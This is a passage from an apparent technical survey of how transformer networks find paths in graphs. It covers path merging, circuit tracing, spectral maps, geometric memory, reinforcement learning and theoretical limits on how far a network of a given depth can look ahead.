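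The researchers ran this method on 2,000 new inputs per network: 100 naive graphs and 100 balanced graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19. For the network trained on the full balanced range, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs in every group. For an untrained network with random weights, it explained 5% of the naive graphs, 5% of the graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others, so the method doesn't detect merging in every network.

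A high score does not mean that the network solved the problem, though. Here are the results for the network that trained on lookaheads up to 12:

| Lookahead | Correct answers | Explained by path merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 76% |
| 12 | 100% | 99% |
| 14 | 96% | 97% |
| 16 | 67% | 92% |
| 19 | 50% | 84% |

At lookahead 19, this network does no better than guessing between two branches, yet the check still finds path merging in 84% of the inputs. The gap is larger for the network trained on naive graphs, which is right 26% of the time at lookahead 5, while path merging explains 88% of the inputs. This is probably because the check tests whether information from the nodes on the correct path reaches the last position through merges. It doesn't test whether the network can distinguish that path from a competing one, which may send information to the same position.

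At lookahead 1, by contrast, the network was always right, but the method found path merging in only three quarters of the inputs. The network may solve some easy graphs in another way, and Saparov and colleagues accept that the networks might use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some examples.

The untrained network is also a fairly weak control, since it does nothing systematic. A stronger one would be a network known to use a shortcut. The network trained on naive graphs comes closest to this, and it got high scores at lookaheads where it mostly gave wrong answers. So the scores are good evidence that these networks merge reachable sets, but weaker evidence that merging produces the right answers. The best evidence that it does comes from the network trained on the full balanced range, which was nearly always right and nearly always showed the merges.

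A smaller analysis in the paper's appendix supports the doubling more directly. It covered 100 graphs with lookahead 9 and recorded, for each node on the correct path, which other node on the path it copied from. In the network trained on the full range, nodes mostly copied from the node one step before them in layers 1 and 2, two steps before them in layer 3, and four steps before them in layer 4, the same distances as in the nine-node chain. The copying ran from earlier nodes to later ones, so each position collected its ancestors, and the search ran backwards from the goal.

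The merge direction was less consistent in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, where merges mostly ran backwards in layers 1 and 4 and forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on a network's random initialization. This comparison can't separate the effect of initialization from that of training data, because it includes only one network of each kind and the two were trained on different data.

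### Merges that fall short

In the nine-node chain, every merge joins the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues call such merges maximal. Suppose the position of node 1 holds {1, 2} and the position of node 2 holds {2, 3}. The merge is maximal if the position of node 1 copies from the position of node 2. Copying instead from a position that holds only {2} would add nothing, so that merge would not be maximal.

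Even the best network, which trained on the full balanced range, did not double its reach everywhere in every layer. Between 69% and 86% of its merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead, compared with 65% to 80% for the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 and 15% to 63% for the one trained on naive graphs.

The group uses this to explain why training on lookaheads up to 12 carried over to 13 and 14 but not much further. Accuracy was 99% at 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and 53% at 17. If the network had learned to make every merge maximal, six layers would cover 32 edges, and lookahead 17 would be no harder than 12. But nothing in training rewards that. The training lookaheads don't line up with powers of two, and the network has more layers than it needs, so it can make wasteful merges and still get every training example right. It therefore learns to merge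 enough for 12 steps and slightly more.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the group did not test it, for instance by training a network with no spare layers and checking whether its merges became maximal. The proportion of maximal merges also differed only slightly between the two balanced networks. At lookahead 16, it was 79% for the network that failed and 84% for the one that succeeded. Which merges fall short may matter more than how many do, since one merge that falls short on the correct path could keep the network from reaching the goal.

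This result complicates the claim that the network has learned "the" path-merging algorithm. Written as a program, the algorithm would keep working beyond 14 steps until the layers ran out. The trained network seems to contain a version that works only over the distances covered in training.

### Networks that can only look back

Saparov and colleagues also trained some networks with the usual restriction that a position cannot attend to later ones. These networks had the same difficulty with larger graphs, but the group extracted the algorithm only from networks without the restriction. The restriction makes full path merging harder. If the edge from 1 to 2 comes before the edge from 2 to 3 in the list, the positions in the first edge can't attend to the second, so the set at node 1 can't grow there and a later position has to join the two edges.

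Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, examined networks with this restriction. They trained a small five-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on several graph tasks, including writing out the shortest path between two nodes, doing the same with labels attached to the nodes, and finding all the triangles or other small patterns in a graph.

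Circuit tracing starts by training transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for the feed-forward parts of the network. Each transcoder unit is meant to respond to one recognisable thing, which makes the computation easier to follow than in the original neurons. The researcher then draws a graph of the tokens and units that contributed to a particular output, keeping only the strongest links.

Dai and colleagues give an example in which the network has to get from node 4 to node 7, and the correct path is 4, 5, 7. The tracer shows that when the network outputs 5, it has combined the edge from 4 to 5 with the edge from 5 to 7. They call this token merging and found it in all three tasks. To measure it, they calculated what share of the tokens picked out by the tracer were real evidence for the network's output. In the task with labelled nodes, the share was 94%, and most of the merging happened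 in layer 3. In the path task, the network gathered the relevant edges mostly in layers 1 and 2 for sparser graphs and relied more on layer 3 for denser ones.

In both accounts, a transformer solves path problems over several layers by joining pieces of the graph that share a node. The two studies used different tools and looked at different kinds of attention, so the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of either method. But the agreement is fairly loose, because any method for finding a two-step path, including a deduction head, has to join two edges through a shared node. Dai and colleagues did not show that every node keeps a reachable set or that the reach doubles from layer to layer. They also say that the effects and limits of circuit tracing need more study.

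The networks trained by Dai's group could also learn each node's possible neighbours, which stayed the same throughout training. The group built one large "backbone" graph for each task and cut every training example from it. In the main path task, the backbone had 50 nodes and each prompt showed at most 10 of them. The networks of Saparov and colleagues could not learn lasting neighbours from the balanced data, because the program draws a new graph and new node numbers for every example.

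The networks learned which nodes are neighbours in the backbone. When the researchers prompted a network with a single node, the neighbours it named were mostly correct. They call this structural memorisation. Where the network stored the neighbours depended on its width. With vectors 192 numbers long, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before any attention, was enough to recover all of a node's neighbours. With vectors 96 numbers long, the information was spread over more layers.

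Dai and colleagues also tracked when the network learned to use the edges in the prompt and when it learned the backbone. For a backbone of 10 nodes, they hid 40% or 60% of the edges in each prompt and measured how often the network's path used only edges in the prompt. In a separate test, they gave the network just a start and a goal and asked for a path that exists in the backbone. The network reached 100% on the test without edges early in training, while its score on using the prompt's edges rose more slowly. With a 50-node backbone and no hidden edges, the network instead learned to use the prompt faster than it learned the whole backbone. Even then, some of its paths used backbone edges that were missing from the prompt.

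## Can a network find paths without searching?

The network trained on trees climbed from the goal, and the networks trained on directed acyclic graphs merged reachable sets. Both methods work through the nodes between the start and the goal. A network could also find paths without doing this if it had a good estimate of the distance from every node to the goal. At each step, it would move to the neighbour closest to the goal. Each choice would take one comparison of the neighbours, however long the path.

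Researchers have found transformers that seem to work this way in two settings. In one, the prompt contains the whole graph, so the network has to estimate distances during the forward pass. In the other, the network has stored a single graph in its weights.

### Shortest paths in two layers

Cohen et al. trained their networks on about a million examples and tested them on half a million more, from graphs that were not in the training data. Each prompt listed a graph's edges in random order, with a marker token after each edge. The two-layer networks reached 99.42% accuracy, while one-layer networks could not learn the task.

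Two layers are very few for finding shortest paths of up to nine edges. In that depth, a deduction head could climb only one edge and path merging could cover two. The longest paths are easier than their length suggests, because a shortest path of nine edges uses all ten nodes and leaves the start with only one neighbour. Paths of intermediate length do require a choice, and the networks mostly got those right too.

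In the second layer, the group found one head that attends to the markers of edges touching the current node and another that attends to the markers of those touching the goal. In the four-head network, each head attended about 25 times as strongly to its edges as to the rest. The first head also attended less to the edge the path had just used, which may keep the network from turning back.

Cohen et al. guessed that, after the first layer, the markers hold positions on a kind of map. They took the map from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvectors of matrices.

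The map starts from the line graph. Every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these new nodes are linked if the original edges share an end. The normalised Laplacian of the line graph is a matrix with one row and one column per edge:

L̄ᵢⱼ = 1 if i = j; −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if i and j are linked; 0 otherwise

where dᵢ is the number of links that i has. An eigenvector of this matrix gives each edge one number. In the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, these numbers change gradually from each edge to its neighbours, so edges that are close together usually get similar numbers. Taking k such eigenvectors gives each edge k coordinates. The first of them is known as the Fiedler vector.

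For each of 10,000 test graphs, Cohen et al. compared the distances between the edges on this map with the distances between the markers' vectors in the network, after reducing those vectors to their main directions of variation. The two sets of distances were very similar. With four eigenvectors and four directions, their cosine similarity (1 would be a perfect match) was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the networks with one, two and four heads. The eight-head network reached at most 0.83, with seven eigenvectors.

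### Spectral Line Navigation by hand

From these two findings, Cohen et al. wrote a path-finding program that uses no neural network. They call it Spectral Line Navigation. It computes the map and then repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

1. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the goal.
2. Measure the distance on the map between each edge in the first group and each edge in the second.
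3. Find the shortest of these distances, and cross the edge from the first group that it belongs to.

Take six nodes in a ring, numbered 1 to 6, with the start at 1 and the goal at 3. The line graph is also a ring of six. Its two smallest non-zero eigenvalues are equal, and their eigenvectors place the edges evenly around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the distances are:

| | Edge 2–3 | Edge 3–4 |
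|---|---|---|
| Edge 1–2 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Edge 1–6 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Edge 1–2 has the smallest distance, so the program moves to 2. Edge 2–3 then touches both the current node and the goal, so its distance is zero and the program moves to 3. If the goal were 4 instead, the two directions would correctly tie, because both routes take three steps.

The method is only approximate, and its result can depend on the number of eigenvectors used. Suppose the edge between 1 and 6 is deleted, leaving the nodes in a row, and the program is at 2 with the goal at 6, so the right step is to 3. With suitable scaling, the Fiedler vector gives the five edges the numbers 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. Edges 1–2 and 2–3 both get 1, so the program cannot choose between them. With a second eigenvector, edge 1–2 is 2.00 away from the goal's edge and edge 2–3 is 2.24 away, so the program moves to 1, a dead end. With a third,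 the distances are 2.83 and 2.24, and it correctly moves to 3.

### How closely the program matches the network

Spectral Line Navigation reached 99.32% on the test set, almost the same as the network. The program needed only one eigenvector for about 80% of the graphs. For the others, Cohen et al. added eigenvectors until it found the shortest path. A network cannot check its answer this way, so the comparison favors the program.

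Similar accuracy is also weak evidence that the program and the network share a method, since any method that solves nearly every graph will score close to the network. An ordinary search algorithm would be right every time and still differ from the network by only 0.58 percentage points. Mistakes on the same graphs would be stronger evidence. The network's errors do at least fit the account, since they mostly occurred where other routes were only slightly longer than the shortest one, which is where imprecise distances would cause the most mistakes.

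These networks can attend only to earlier positions, so the marker of an early edge cannot reflect the edges that come after it. Cohen et al. reduced this effect by shuffling and relabelling each graph 100 times and averaging the distances. They therefore measured the high similarity between the two maps on an average over 100 forward passes, but the network has to choose a step from the map in a single pass.

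The researchers also predicted that a network with vectors shorter than 45 numbers should lack room for the map of a ten-node graph, which can have up to 45 edges. Networks with 64 numbers learned the task, and a network with 32 did not. The smaller network learned when graphs were limited to 25 edges but failed at 35. These results fit the prediction, though many other methods that keep track of every edge would also need more room for larger graphs.

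All this evidence is correlational. Cohen et al. did not move an edge's vector on the map to see whether the network then chose a different step. Their account is a good hypothesis about what the network computes, but it has been tested less than the climb in the tree network. It also does not explain how a single layer could compute anything like these eigenvectors from a shuffled list of edges.

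### A map in the weights

When the graph never changes, the network can learn it over the course of training. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used directed acyclic graphs of 200 nodes in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*. The training data contained every edge as a one-step path, and longer paths between some node pairs. At test time, the network received a start and a goal that it had not seen together.

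To find the mechanism, they reduced the network to one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward part. Its attention went almost entirely to the goal and the current node. They then wrote a simplified version of the computation. Take the vector that the head copies from the goal, add the vector that it copies from the current node, and output the node whose own embedding has the largest inner product with the sum:

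score(k) = v_goal · e_k + v_current · e_k

Here e_k is the embedding of candidate node k. On 500 unseen pairs, this rule found valid paths 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the full network. Over 75% of its paths were identical to the network's, which is better evidence that the two use the same method than accuracy alone.

The two terms have different jobs. A basic identity of probability gives:

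log P(next | current, goal) = log P(goal | next, current) + log P(next, current) − log P(goal, current)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. The middle term rules out nodes that the current node has no edge to. The first term is the chance that a path through the candidate ends at the goal. If this chance falls off exponentially with distance, the best choice is the child closest to the goal. Khona and colleagues present this as an approximate argument, and the embeddings support it. The inner product between the goal's vector and a candidate's embedding shrinks as the distance between the two nodes in the graph grows.

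This also explains why the network's paths were shorter on average than the actual paths between the same nodes, although the training data didn't favour short ones. Candidates near the goal get higher scores, so the network tends to take the shorter route.

The map can be compact. The one-layer network needed embeddings of only about 20 numbers to handle all unseen pairs in a 200-node graph, and its performance dropped abruptly with smaller ones. A two-layer network learned the two parts separately. It first stopped using edges that don't exist, then began learning to end its paths at the goal from about the 200th training step.

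### Adjacency, reachability and the missing links

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) derived a similar formula theoretically in *ALPINE*. Their ideal path-finder uses two tables. The adjacency table A has A[i,k] = 1 if there is an edge from i to k, and the reachability table R has R[t,k] = 1 if some path leads from k to t. At node i with goal t, the path-finder picks any node k for which A[i,k] and R[t,k] are both 1, then repeats from k. If the tables are correct, it cannot fail, even though it never looks more than one step ahead.

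The first main theorem is that, for any graph, there is a transformer with one layer, one head and an embedding size proportional to the number of nodes that can carry out this procedure with an arbitrarily low error rate. The feed-forward weights hold A and the attention weights hold R.

Their second theorem is about what gradient descent, the usual training method, will put there. They analysed a simplified transformer whose score for a candidate is the sum of two learned weights:

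score(k) = W^M[current, k] + W^V[goal, k]

If k never followed the current node in the training data, every training step pushes W^M[current, k] lower. If k did follow it at least once, the push reverses when the weight gets low enough, so the weights for real edges end up higher than the others. W^V learns in the same way whether k has appeared after the start on some training path to that goal.

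So the network learns that one node can reach another only if a training path shows it. Suppose the training paths include 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 → 5, and the test asks for a path from 1 to 5. Node 2 gets a high score from W^M, because 1 has an edge to it, but W^V adds nothing to its score, because no training path to 5 went through 2. Node 4 gets support from W^V, but 1 has no edge to it. The scores don't favor 2, so the network may output 4, which would make the path invalid.

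The theorem covers the simplified network, but standard transformers trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes behaved much as it predicts. In the one-layer networks on the two smaller graph sizes, reachable pairs not shown in the training paths had almost the same weights as unreachable pairs. Accuracy was much lower on most test pairs that required joining several training paths, even with six layers and six heads. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Next-token loss is lowest when the network matches how often each step occurs in the data, so inferring an unseen link would raise the loss.

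That seems to conflict with the success on unseen pairs in the 200-node graphs. The training data may explain much of the difference. Khona and colleagues chose a fifth of all connected pairs and included every path between each pair in the training data. Most nodes that can reach a given goal had therefore probably appeared on some path to it. If so, the test pairs required few links that were missing from the training data.

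### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own paths and receives rewards for good ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, extended the analysis to this kind of training. It used a one-layer transformer and a random graph of 100 nodes, with about 20% of the reachable pairs in the training set.

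Policy gradient, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning of language models, is close to ordinary training. If a correct path gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is the same as in next-token training on the correct paths the network has just produced. Its advantage is that the network keeps producing correct paths that weren't in the original data, which adds new reachable pairs to its training. In the experiment, test accuracy rose under policy gradient but fell with continued training on the original paths.

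The network's paths became less varied as training went on, even after it solved every training pair, until it gave just one path per pair. Test accuracy then began to decline. A penalty for moving too far from the starting network kept more variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

The other method they studied was Q-learning, in which the network's score for a step estimates its long-run value. The target for each score is the immediate reward plus the best score available at the next node. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for using an edge that doesn't exist. If training tries every combination of goal, current node and next node often enough, the scores converge to:

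score(k) = A[current, k] + R[goal, k] − 1

for every node k except the goal itself, whose score is 1 if it is next to the current node and 0 otherwise. R is now the true reachability table. In the example above, stepping from 4 to 5 earns 1. The step from 3 to 4 then gets a value of 1, because its best next step is worth 1, and so do the steps from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2. The network can learn that 2 leads to 5 without seeing a path that contains both. The step from 1 to 4 gets 0, since the penalty cancels the value of being at 4.

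With this reward, Q-learning did clearly better than policy gradient on unseen pairs. When the only reward was for a complete valid path, Q-learning's accuracy was near zero on both training and test pairs. So learning the links that *ALPINE* found missing seems to depend partly on feedback for individual steps. The final network still chooses each step with one lookup, because the chaining took place during training.

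### When distant nodes become neighbours

These results come from graphs with at most a few hundred nodes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) used star graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and branches of six to ten steps. Each network memorised a single graph from examples of its individual edges. It also learned one task, naming the first node on the path from the centre to a given leaf.

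The networks were trained on this question for 75% of the branches and tested on the rest. They had seen the separate edges of the test branches but never the paths. They got no feedback on later steps, so they couldn't learn the easy end of the path first. Even so, their accuracy reached up to 100%. When the same kind of graph appears in the prompt, networks trained on next-token prediction fail even on tiny examples.

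This is surprising if a network stores edges as a lookup table, with an arbitrary vector for each node and a weight matrix that records which vectors go together. Finding the first node would require looking up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on up to ten times. Training would not reward a partly correct chain, so the time needed to learn the full chain should grow exponentially with its length.

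Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the networks arrange the node vectors so that their positions reflect the whole graph. The vector of a leaf lies closer to the first node on its own branch than to the first nodes of other branches. The network can therefore answer by picking the centre's neighbour most similar to the leaf, which replaces a chain of up to ten lookups with one comparison. They call this form of storage geometric memory.

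The arrangement appeared even in networks trained only on separate edges, with no path questions. These networks did well on unseen branches after further training on just the first node. When the researchers froze the node vectors, the networks failed to learn the path task. This is more direct evidence than a similarity between maps because it shows that learning the task depends on the vectors being free to change.

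The paper's title states that it is unclear why the networks learned a geometry instead of a lookup table. They had enough room for a table, since a layer with vectors of about 400 numbers can store roughly 160,000 associations. On tiny graphs, a lookup table took two training steps to form, while the geometry took about 100. The table is also not much longer to write down than the geometry.

A smaller model with only node vectors and no layers in between provides a partial explanation. Its vectors converged to a few of the graph's leading eigenvectors, closely related to those that Cohen et al. used. Leading eigenvectors carry long-range information because they dominate high powers of the adjacency matrix, whose entries count the long walks between nodes. The transformers' geometry was similar but less orderly, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that some lookup storage is mixed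 in.

They think *ALPINE* did not find this ability because its networks trained only on paths and not on separate edges. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues included every edge as a one-step path in a ten-node experiment and still found no reachability in the weights beyond what appeared in training. But the network in that experiment used fixed vectors with a separate slot for each node, so it could not have formed a geometry. Nobody seems to have run the two set-ups side by side.

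The result covers only star graphs and a harder, tree-like variant, and for the large graphs the training data had to include every edge in both directions. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) also suggests that the training data matter. It compares transformers trained on exploratory movement through a space with transformers trained on shortest paths. Those trained on exploration developed a map that generalised, whereas those trained on shortest paths learned methods tied to the particular route, including brittle shortcuts.

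A later theoretical paper, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), examines how much a network can store this way. It models the vector for a subject as the sum of the vectors for its attributes, with a small feed-forward part that picks out the relevant attribute. The dimension of the vectors then only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts per relation. For questions that chain several facts, the paper proves a trade-off between storage capacity and depth when the network cannot write out intermediate steps. The facts in its experiments are random pairings, so they lack a larger structure, such as a star graph's, that a geometry could exploit.

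### Is following a map planning?

Those who view this as planning point to the information the network uses. The distance from a candidate to the goal measures how much of the path would remain, so it is a fact about later steps. The network uses that distance to choose, and its choice changes with the goal. It can also find routes between pairs of nodes that never appeared together in training. Like distances, reachable sets don't list the remaining steps in order, yet few people would deny that a network that computes them for a new graph is looking ahead. A program with an exact table of distances would also find perfect paths without searching.

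The argument against internal search is that the network may never represent any particular later step. It picks a neighbour that scores well, and the next forward pass chooses the step after that. If the graph is stored in the weights, most of the computation happened during training, and the forward pass retrieves a stored estimate. Such a network might well keep recommending a route even when told in the prompt that one of the route's edges had been removed, whereas a search over the current edges would find another route if one existed.

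This objection has much less force when the graph is in the prompt. The two-layer networks of Cohen et al. are given a new graph each time, so any map has to come from edges they have just read, including edges far from the current node. If the networks compute such a map in one pass, as Cohen et al. propose, this is internal planning by the definition used so far, even though they don't trace a path. It is uncertain whether they do. When the graph is stored in the weights, there is better evidence that the network has a map, but less reason to call its use planning.

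One experiment by Khona and colleagues falls between the two settings. They trained a network on ten graphs of 100 nodes each, and used example paths in the prompt to show how some of the graphs were connected. The network could find paths through chains of graphs in orders it had never seen, as long as the chains were no longer than those in training. A preliminary analysis of its attention suggested that it treated the points where paths crossed between graphs as subgoals. When the prompt contained two chains to the same goal, the network strongly preferred the one that came first.

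## How far ahead can a network of a given depth look?

Each layer can only build on what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how far ahead a network can look in one forward pass. This limit grows slowly or very quickly with depth, depending on how much a layer can copy at once.

### One edge per layer, or twice as many

In the tree network's climb, layer 1 only prepares the edges, and each later layer adds one edge. Path merging covers one edge in layer 1 and can then double the distance with each layer. If rₗ is the number of edges covered after layer ℓ, then:

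climbing: r₁ = 0 and rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + 1, so L layers cover L − 1 edges

merging: r₁ = 1 and rₗ = 2rₗ₋₁, so L layers cover 2^(L−1) edges

A network needs 21 layers to find a goal 20 edges away by climbing, but only six by merging. The six-layer figure assumes that every merge is as large as possible, and it doesn't count any layer needed to pick a step from the finished sets.

Merging works only if a position can copy from distant nodes. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) considers networks in which a node can attend only to its neighbours in the graph, so information moves just one edge per layer. The paper also states that, even with unrestricted attention, following k edges takes a number of layers proportional to k if k grows with the size of the input. That cannot be right in general, because several constructions described below need only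 about log k layers.

### Why a layer can triple the distance

Ye, Fu and colleagues prove a bound that triples with each layer, rather than doubling, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (October 2025; ICML 2026). Their network must say, for every pair of nodes in a graph whose edges run both ways, whether any path joins them. A simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task for every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the longest distance between any two connected nodes.

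The input is a table instead of an edge list. Each node is one token, and its vector has a 1 for the node itself and for each of its neighbours. Every position can attend to every other, and each layer appends its result to the vector instead of adding it.

Suppose that each node's vector marks all the nodes within m edges. To compare two nodes, the layer multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is positive if the two sets share at least one node, which can happen when the nodes are up to 2m edges apart. The first node then copies the second node's set, which extends another m edges. In matrix form, with A as the table of neighbours:

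(A^m · A^m) · A^m = A^(3m)

In path merging, by contrast, a position looks for a node in its own set, at most m edges away. Copying that node's set extends the reach to as many as 2m edges. The extra factor comes from matching whole sets against each other.

In a chain of ten nodes numbered 1 to 10, node 1 starts with the set {1, 2} and node 3 with {2, 3, 4}. These sets share node 2, so after layer 1, node 1 has {1, 2, 3, 4}. By then, node 7 has {4, …, 10}, which shares node 4 with node 1's set. After layer 2, node 1's set therefore contains the whole chain, which is nine edges long.

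This works because the edges run both ways. With directed edges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 2, the sets of nodes reachable from 1 and 3 overlap at 2, but 1 cannot reach 3. To triple the distance in a directed graph, a network would have to compare the nodes that one position can reach with the nodes that can reach the other, so it would need to store both kinds of set.

Ye and colleagues also prove that their network cannot do better if it has no negative weights and the graph has at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 nodes. For any such weights, they construct a graph of diameter 3^L + 1 on which the network gets some pair wrong. If some layer links two unconnected nodes, only a limited number of other nodes can have contributed to that mistake. They can therefore build a graph that keeps those nodes and also contains a path longer than the limit, and the network repeats its mistake on that graph. If no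 layer ever makes such a mistake, the sets grow at most threefold per layer, and the network fails to link the two ends of a path that is one edge too long.

Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, even though their weights could be negative. With two layers and 24-node graphs, the simplified network was at least 99% accurate only for pairs up to nine edges apart. With three layers and 64-node graphs, the cutoff was 27. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to nine edges.

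### When positions can only look back

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how masked attention (the usual restriction to earlier positions) limits look-ahead on a single unbranched chain. The prompt lists the chain's edges in some order and ends with the start node, and the network has to follow the chain from there. They assume the network's vectors are wide enough to hold everything copied into them.

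The order of the edges affects how many of them one position can combine in a layer. If the list is 1 2 · 2 3 · 3 4, then in layer 2 the position of the edge from 2 to 3 can attend to the edge from 1 to 2, but not to the edge from 3 to 4, which comes later. The position of the last edge can attend to the edge from 2 to 3, but it shares no node with the first edge. So no position can hold more than two edges after this layer. If the list is 1 2 · 3 4 · 2 3, the edge from 2 to 3 comes last and can attend to both of the others in the same layer, so its position holds all three.

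From layer 2 onwards, the last position adds one piece of the chain per layer. The pieces available to it double in length if the edges are in order, and can triple if the order is ideal:

edges in order: 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−2) = 2^(L−1) − 1 steps

ideal order: 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−2) = (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps

The in-order list is the worst case, so every other order falls between these two values. For three layers, the range is three to four steps, and Tian and colleagues report that a trained three-layer network with wide enough vectors reached the maximum. The upper limit also holds without the mask, because they derived it by ignoring the mask.

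### A horizon for graphs with branches

Following a chain and deciding whether two nodes are connected are both easier than planning a route, because neither requires a choice between branches. The network that Ma and Sojoudi (November 2026) built by hand for directed graphs does have to choose. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can tell which children of the current node lead to the goal if the goal is at most

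1 + 2^(k−3)

edges from the current node. They also provide proofs of all their theoretical results in the proof-checking language Lean.

Only k − 3 of the layers double the reach, because the first two prepare the edges and their neighbours, and the last makes the choice. The 1 in the formula is the step from the current node to the child. Ideal merging reaches almost four times as far in a deep network, because it uses no layer for the choice and already covers one edge after layer 1.

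The construction uses unmasked attention and a fixed number of heads per layer, and it needs precise numbers. Each set stores a count for every node, roughly the number of routes that lead there. The largest possible count is more than squared with each doubling, so the number of bits needed about doubles.

The network checks only whether the goal is within range and doesn't compare distances. Suppose u has edges to v and to the goal g, and v also has an edge to g. With three layers, the horizon is two edges, so both v and g pass the test. If v comes first in the network's fixed tie-breaking order, the network goes through v and takes two steps instead of one.

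The theorem shows that a network with this reach exists, but not that training would produce one, since the paper's training results cover only two-layer networks that write out their search. The theorem also doesn't set an upper limit on how far other networks can look ahead.

### Logarithmic depth

If reach doubles or triples with each layer, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a more general version of this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They compared transformers with a standard model of parallel computing, in which many machines with small memories work in rounds and exchange messages after each round. A transformer can imitate R rounds with R + 1 layers. Known algorithms in that model find the connected parts of a graph in about log D rounds, where D is the diameter, so a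 transformer can find them in a number of layers proportional to log D.

They also argue that no transformer of limited width can do much better. The argument relies on a well-known conjecture that such machines need about log N rounds to tell a single ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. The limit on width is essential because if a vector could hold N numbers, one position could collect the entire input, and the feed-forward part, which their theory allows to compute any function, could solve the problem without further layers.

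Sanford and colleagues give an exact number of layers for one task, in which the network starts from a token, finds where that token last appeared, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. A masked transformer with a single head per layer and vectors of constant length can do this in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so L layers allow up to 2^(L−1) − 1 repetitions, the same as for the in-order chain above. They found that the number of layers trained transformers needed increased at the same values of k.

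Asymptotic bounds on depth usually omit constants, which can matter more than the logarithm in networks with only a few layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough to decide whether two nodes in an n-node graph are connected. That is 28 layers for 32 nodes, so the theorem does not cover a six-layer network.

Adding layers cannot fully solve the problem, because any given network has a fixed number of them and chains can always get longer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, for any fixed depth, there are chain problems on which a network that must answer immediately stays a fixed margin below a perfect score. A single-layer network can solve the same task if it writes out the intermediate steps.

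### The rules side by side

The table gives the number of edges, or steps along a chain, that each rule allows for networks of different depths.

| Rule | Attention | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing from the goal, L − 1 | masked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Choosing a child in a directed graph, 1 + 2^(L−3) | unmasked | – | 2 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
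| Repeated lookup, 2^(L−1) − 1 | masked | 1 | 3 | 7 | 31 | 127 |
| Ideal merging, 2^(L−1) | unmasked | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Single chain, worst to best edge order | masked | 1 | 3–4 | 7–13 | 31–121 | 127–1,093 |
| Connectivity in an undirected graph, 3^L | unmasked | 9 | 27 | 81 | 729 | 6,561 |

The bottom row looks far better than the others partly because each token in its network's input already contains all of a node's neighbours, whereas a network that reads an edge list has to use its first layer to put the edges together. This difference alone accounts for a factor of three.

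The rows also assume very different vector lengths. Repeated lookup needs only vectors of constant length. In the connectivity network, the vector doubles in length with each layer, so after eight layers it has 512 numbers for every node in the graph. A path of 6,561 edges has 6,562 nodes, so each vector would have more than three million numbers. The connectivity row shows how fast information can spread, but no one could train a network of that size on the task.

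The rows also cover different tasks. In the connectivity row, the network only has to answer yes or no, so it can succeed without identifying the next step. In the chain and lookup rows, it has to follow a single line to its end but never has to choose between branches. Only the second row gives a guarantee about choosing between branches in a general graph, and that guarantee is a minimum for one hand-built network. The 3^L row is an exact limit for its type of network, under the stated assumptions. The figures for ideal merging are calculated, and Saparov and colleagues found that many merges fell short of the ideal even in their best network.

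### Past the limit

When the goal is too far to reach by climbing, the tree network relies on partial paths at register tokens and on its leaf rule. Saparov and colleagues used graphs with a lookahead of at most 20, so they never tested their six-layer networks at the ideal limit of 32 edges.

Ye and colleagues studied what happens when training graphs contain distances beyond the limit. They first trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks almost always got every pair right. The group then tested them on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate, fully connected groups of ten nodes. The share of graphs with every pair right fell to nearly zero, even though the longest path in these graphs has nine edges, which is within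 reach of two layers.

The networks had learned a shortcut based on degree, the number of links a node has. In a random graph, two nodes with many links are usually connected, so a network can often guess correctly without tracing a path. This rule fails on the two fully linked groups, because every node has nine links but no path joins the groups.

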